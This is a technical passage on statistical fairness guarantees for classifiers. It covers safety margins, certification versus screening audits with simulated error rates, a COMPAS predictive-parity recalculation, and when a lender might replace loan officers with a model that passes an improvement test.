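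Excess error is the classifier's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier within the fairness limit. A safety margin adds at most about |λ| times its width to the excess error, because |λ| is the rate at which the lowest possible error rises as the limit gets stricter. For equal opportunity, |λ| is never above 1 if the classifier can use group membership, so tightening the limit by 0.01 lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. Without group membership, |λ| can be as large as 1/ε, where ε is the fairness limit. With a limit of 0.05, the same tightening could lower accuracy by up to 20 points.

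Hou and Zhang also prove that if the limit is smaller than roughly the sampling error, every method that guarantees meeting it has substantial excess classification error in some populations.

The researchers' proven margin is too wide to use. With a limit of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, their formula would require about 230 million people who repaid in each group. They did not try to find the narrowest margin, and their experiments use a much smaller one that the theorem does not cover. The table shows simulations with 1,000 training records and 1,000 reserved records, in which decisions do not use group membership. The bias score method was described earlier, and the plug-in rule is another correction without a margin.

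| Limit | Method | Average test disparity | 95th percentile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | With margin | 0.043 | 0.091 | 31.2% |
| 0.08 | Bias scores | 0.082 | 0.157 | 27.8% |
| 0.08 | Plug-in rule | 0.097 | 0.202 | 27.2% |
| 0.20 | With margin | 0.131 | 0.198 | 25.3% |
| 0.20 | Bias scores | 0.200 | 0.274 | 22.4% |
| 0.20 | Plug-in rule | 0.213 | 0.308 | 22.1% |

Without a margin, a method could meet the limit on average and still exceed it in many individual runs. The margin prevented most of these failures but raised the error rate by about three to four percentage points. The 95th percentile of 0.091 is slightly above the limit of 0.08, but measurement error on the 5,000 test records could explain the difference.

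### Proving a violation or screening for one

An outside auditor may start from the opposite assumption, that a model is acceptable until the data show otherwise. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) separates two tasks for such an auditor. In certification, the auditor declares a violation only on strong evidence, because a false accusation is harmful. Screening is meant to give early warnings, so the auditor accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations.

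Failing to prove a violation doesn't prove compliance. For the lender's selection rates and a limit of 0.05, 95 per cent tests in each direction give three possible results:

| Test cases | Evidence of compliance | Undecided | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Up to 0.011 | 0.011 to 0.089 | Above 0.089 |
| 20,000 | Up to 0.038 | 0.038 to 0.062 | Above 0.062 |

Tang and colleagues' certification test, CEL, compares how well the data fit any disparity within the tolerance with how well they fit a disparity of any size. In large samples, the probability that it wrongly declares a disparity above the tolerance is 5 per cent when the true disparity equals the tolerance and approaches zero when it is smaller. They also propose two screening tests, SEL and the more sensitive ASEL. They simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 people each, using a measure with a standard deviation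 of 1 and a tolerance of 0.25.

| Simulated audit | CEL | SEL | ASEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disparity in any group: audits with a false flag | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| Every group exactly at the tolerance: audits with a false flag | 5% | 27% | 90% |
| Every group 0.20 above it: violations found | 12% | 18% | 46% |
| Every group 0.50 above it: violations found | 91% | 89% | 95% |

Besides raising false alarms, the screening tests detect fewer violations than they could, because part of each statistic compares two random halves of the same group, which carries no information about the group's disparity. For a single group exactly at the tolerance, ASEL raises an alarm 12.6 per cent of the time in large samples. With the same false alarm rate, an ordinary one-sided test would find 80 per cent of violations two standard errors above the tolerance, compared with 74 per cent for ASEL.

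Tang and colleagues also used CEL to test predictive parity in COMPAS. Among defendants labelled high-risk, Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants, and the 90 per cent lower bound on the difference was 2.51 percentage points. Using CEL, they certified a violation with a tolerance of one percentage point, at both the 90 and 95 per cent levels, but not with a tolerance of three.

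This calculation treats the rate for white defendants as exact, although it also comes from a sample. In ProPublica's published counts, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants with a high-risk label reoffended, as did 505 of 854 white defendants. Including the sampling error for both groups lowers the 90 per cent bound to about 1.3 points and the 95 per cent bound to about 0.6. The one-point violation would then hold only at the 90 per cent level.

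Screening for models that might fail a release test would mean swapping the two hypotheses. Tang and colleagues say a powerful procedure for this is still hard to construct.

### When a strict test rejects a fair model

Critics can object that the result of a strict release test depends mostly on the size of the dataset. The table gives the probability of passing the direct test for selection rates when the limit is 0.05.

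| Population disparity | 2,000 test cases | 20,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.36 | Over 0.99 |
| 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.08 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

With 2,000 cases, the test rejects a perfectly fair model nearly two-thirds of the time. So a lender with little data might discard a good model, and fairness would be hardest to certify for small groups.

Defenders of the test can reply that a rejection shows a lack of evidence that the model is fair, not that it is unfair. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) acknowledges that there may be no useful algorithm that can give the guarantee when the limit, the permitted failure probability and the dataset are all very small. Releasing the model anyway would transfer the risk to applicants. More data can solve the problem. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* requires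 its algorithm to be consistent, meaning that the probability of returning a fair model approaches 1 as the data grow, provided one exists. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing a perfectly fair model, the lender would need about 4,800 cases when testing selection rates and 28,000 when testing true positive rates.

This reply is weaker if the lender's current process is worse than the rejected model. Suppose loan officers' decisions have a known disparity of 0.12, and the new model has a measured disparity of 0.04 on 2,000 cases. The model fails the test because its upper bound is 0.079, but that bound is well below 0.12.

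In such cases, a developer can test whether the new model improves on the current process. Thomas and colleagues did this in simulations of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. The algorithm kept the existing dosing policy until it had strong evidence that a new one would not increase low blood sugar. It found safe improvements with one to five months of data, and in 200 trials it never adopted a policy that made low blood sugar more common. A lender could use the same rule to decide when to replace the loan officers' decisions with the new model, and keep collecting the data needed to test the model against the limit of 0.05.
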